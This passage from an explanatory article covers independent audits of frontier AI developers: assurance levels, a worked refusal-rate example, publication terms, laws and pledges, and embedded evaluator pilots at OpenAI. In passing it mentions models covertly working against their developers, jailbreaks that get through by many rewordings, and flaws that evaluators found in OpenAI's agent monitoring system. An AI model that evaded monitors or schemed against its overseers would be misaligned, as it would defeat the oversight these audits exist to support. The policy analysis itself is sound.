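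| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs from all relevant computers, and any site at short notice | Use several independent teams, and take hardware samples apart | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which they suggest could include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. AAL-4 is meant for the highest stakes, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

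In January 2026, AAL-1 was considered achievable, and AAL-2 was expected to be achievable by mid-2026. AAL-3 looked very difficult, and AAL-4 looked infeasible without new technology. The cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June roughly fits AAL-1. OpenAI gave METR access through an interface to the finished model and a "railfree" version. It also shared the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire about key claims. METR could test the model for itself but had to trust much of what OpenAI said about the company.

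### One claim at three depths

An invented claim shows what deeper access adds. A developer says that its chatbot "refuses 99% of dangerous requests".

An auditor with access only to the interface writes 1,000 dangerous requests, and the chatbot refuses 990. Her 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%, so the developer's claim of 99% holds for requests like hers, sent one at a time. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November paper in which Anthropic warned that refusal rates and single-prompt tests can miss what happens as a conversation develops. If every new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who tried 69 wordings would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one through. The auditor can test long conversations too, but she can't tell from the interface how the developer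 arrived at 99%.

The developer now gives her the logs of its own test, which contain 10,000 requests and 9,900 replies that a program marked as refusals. She reads 300 of those replies, chosen at random, and finds six that begin with an apology but give the dangerous information anyway. If 2% of all the marked refusals are like this, the chatbot gave about 298 dangerous answers instead of 100, and the true refusal rate was about 97%. She might also learn from the logs that the developer had tested eight versions of the chatbot and reported the best.

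Next she interviews staff and inspects the company's systems. An engineer mentions that one large customer has the safety filter switched off. That customer sends a fifth of all the requests, and without the filter the model refuses only 85% of dangerous ones. If dangerous requests are equally common everywhere, the overall rate is

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 85% = 94.6%.

Dangerous answers are then more than five times as common as the developer's claim implied. She could not have learned this from the test logs, because the developer had tested only the standard product. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company as a whole. They warn that it can also happen when a company changes its settings after the audit, when safe components become unsafe in combination, or when a company protects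 its public product well but leaves the model's weights easy to steal. A thief with the weights can run the model without any filter.

Even with access to staff, an auditor may miss important information if the company chooses whom the auditor meets. In the example, the company might not have chosen the engineer.

### What the auditor may publish

An auditor may be free to publish everything, or the company may have the right to remove confidential passages, restrict her to a summary, or veto the report. The company also needs time to fix a security flaw before attackers can read about it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include a delay for this purpose. A delay with a fixed end protects the public better than one that lasts until the company is ready.

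The Election Assistance Commission did not disclose its decision about Ciber at the time. The public learned of it from The New York Times in January 2007, after the November elections, so officials who used machines that Ciber had tested had no reason to give their results extra scrutiny.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.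 OpenAI said that it removes confidential information but does not seek approval over the whole text.

Redaction can distort a report because the facts that reveal a danger may also be trade secrets. An auditor's right to say what is missing is a useful safeguard. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive people, obtained this right for its work at OpenAI and describes it as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right, but it is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

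Conversations with employees are harder to use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that let Apollo publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that information is missing but not what the employee said.

### What follows from a bad finding

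After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Regulators around the world grounded it only after the second crash.

If those who commission an audit agree in advance what will happen after a serious finding, they can avoid improvising. The company might have to repair the fault and pass a retest, tell its customers, or delay a release. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should lapse automatically when the system changes significantly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

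Without a retest, the company is the only source for the claim that it has fixed the problem. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial from July and August 2026 in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose on their own where OpenAI had redacted it.

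### Duties and pledges in December 2026

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and ask for access to the source code. It can also evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but they do not guarantee that every model gets an audit.

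The US law closest to a regular audit requirement is Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. California has taken up the idea of a registry of AI auditors. A registry helps buyers find auditors, but a listing is little evidence of their quality unless somebody examines them or their past work.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would go further if it became law. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July that the bill would require larger developers to have their compliance independently audited every year, with an additional auditing regime for the very largest.

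Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A signatory could claim to have met this commitment even if it hired a friendly auditor for only a week.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than this in September, when both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst harm could come from models that a company uses internally, and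 the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model.

### What the companies have done since October

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Their assignments differ considerably, according to the terms that thezvi, Transluce and Apollo Research describe:

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
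| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a longer study intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

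These assignments give outsiders access to more than a model's interface. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI promising source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

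None of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. The pilots have some of the access that Brundage and colleagues specify for AAL-2, but their scope is much narrower.

The first public dispute began within three weeks, in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused,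 so outsiders can't yet judge who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo to have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo's final report has no announced date.

Anthropic has disclosed less about its arrangement. According to Reuters, the company said in September that it was still working out what Faculty could examine and how Faculty would report.

### Objections to audits, and the replies

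There may be too few people who can do this work. Many experts hold shares in AI companies, and an evaluator needs to understand both the technology and how large organisations make decisions. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time, which would further limit who is available. Brundage and colleagues would apply the strictest rules to lead auditors and let people with closer ties to the companies do narrow technical jobs if they disclose those ties. They also propose accreditation and partnerships between large professional firms and specialist groups. Both should eventually increase the supply of evaluators, but Illinois's audits start in little more than a year.

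Giving auditors access creates risks, since a spy or a careless evaluator could leak a model's weights or help a competitor. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict controls. In the METR and Redwood trial, OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and kept its laptops in the building, which suggests that similar controls can work for AI. But employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague. A company can reduce this problem by letting auditors talk to staff in private while supervising access to the most sensitive files.

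The cost of audits is hardest on small firms. At the estimated prices, an AAL-1 audit would take 6% to 12% of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year. Proponents would therefore limit audits to developers near the frontier and, as in the FRONTIER Act, make the heaviest duties depend on size. This protects most companies that only build products on someone else's model. A small developer with a very capable model would still have to pay for an audit. There is a reasonable case for that, since a dangerous model is no safer when its developer is small.

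The most serious objection is that an audit can give a company credibility without finding much. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's description of the restrictions largely matches the assessors' own. Evaluators also told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a system behaves outside the test.

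The value of a clean audit report depends on how often auditors find the flaws that exist. If half of all developers have a serious flaw, and auditors find it in only one case in ten and never raise a false alarm, a developer with a clean report still has a 47% chance of having the flaw, compared with 50% before the audit. If auditors find it in eight cases out of ten, the chance falls to 17%. The public may find both reports equally reassuring.

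Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They want every report to state its assurance level, its assumptions and what the auditors could not examine. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Inspectors could, for example, plant known faults in a test system and record how many each auditor finds. Until such figures exist, a reader can judge a clean report mainly by what the auditor had access to and whether she has reported problems before.
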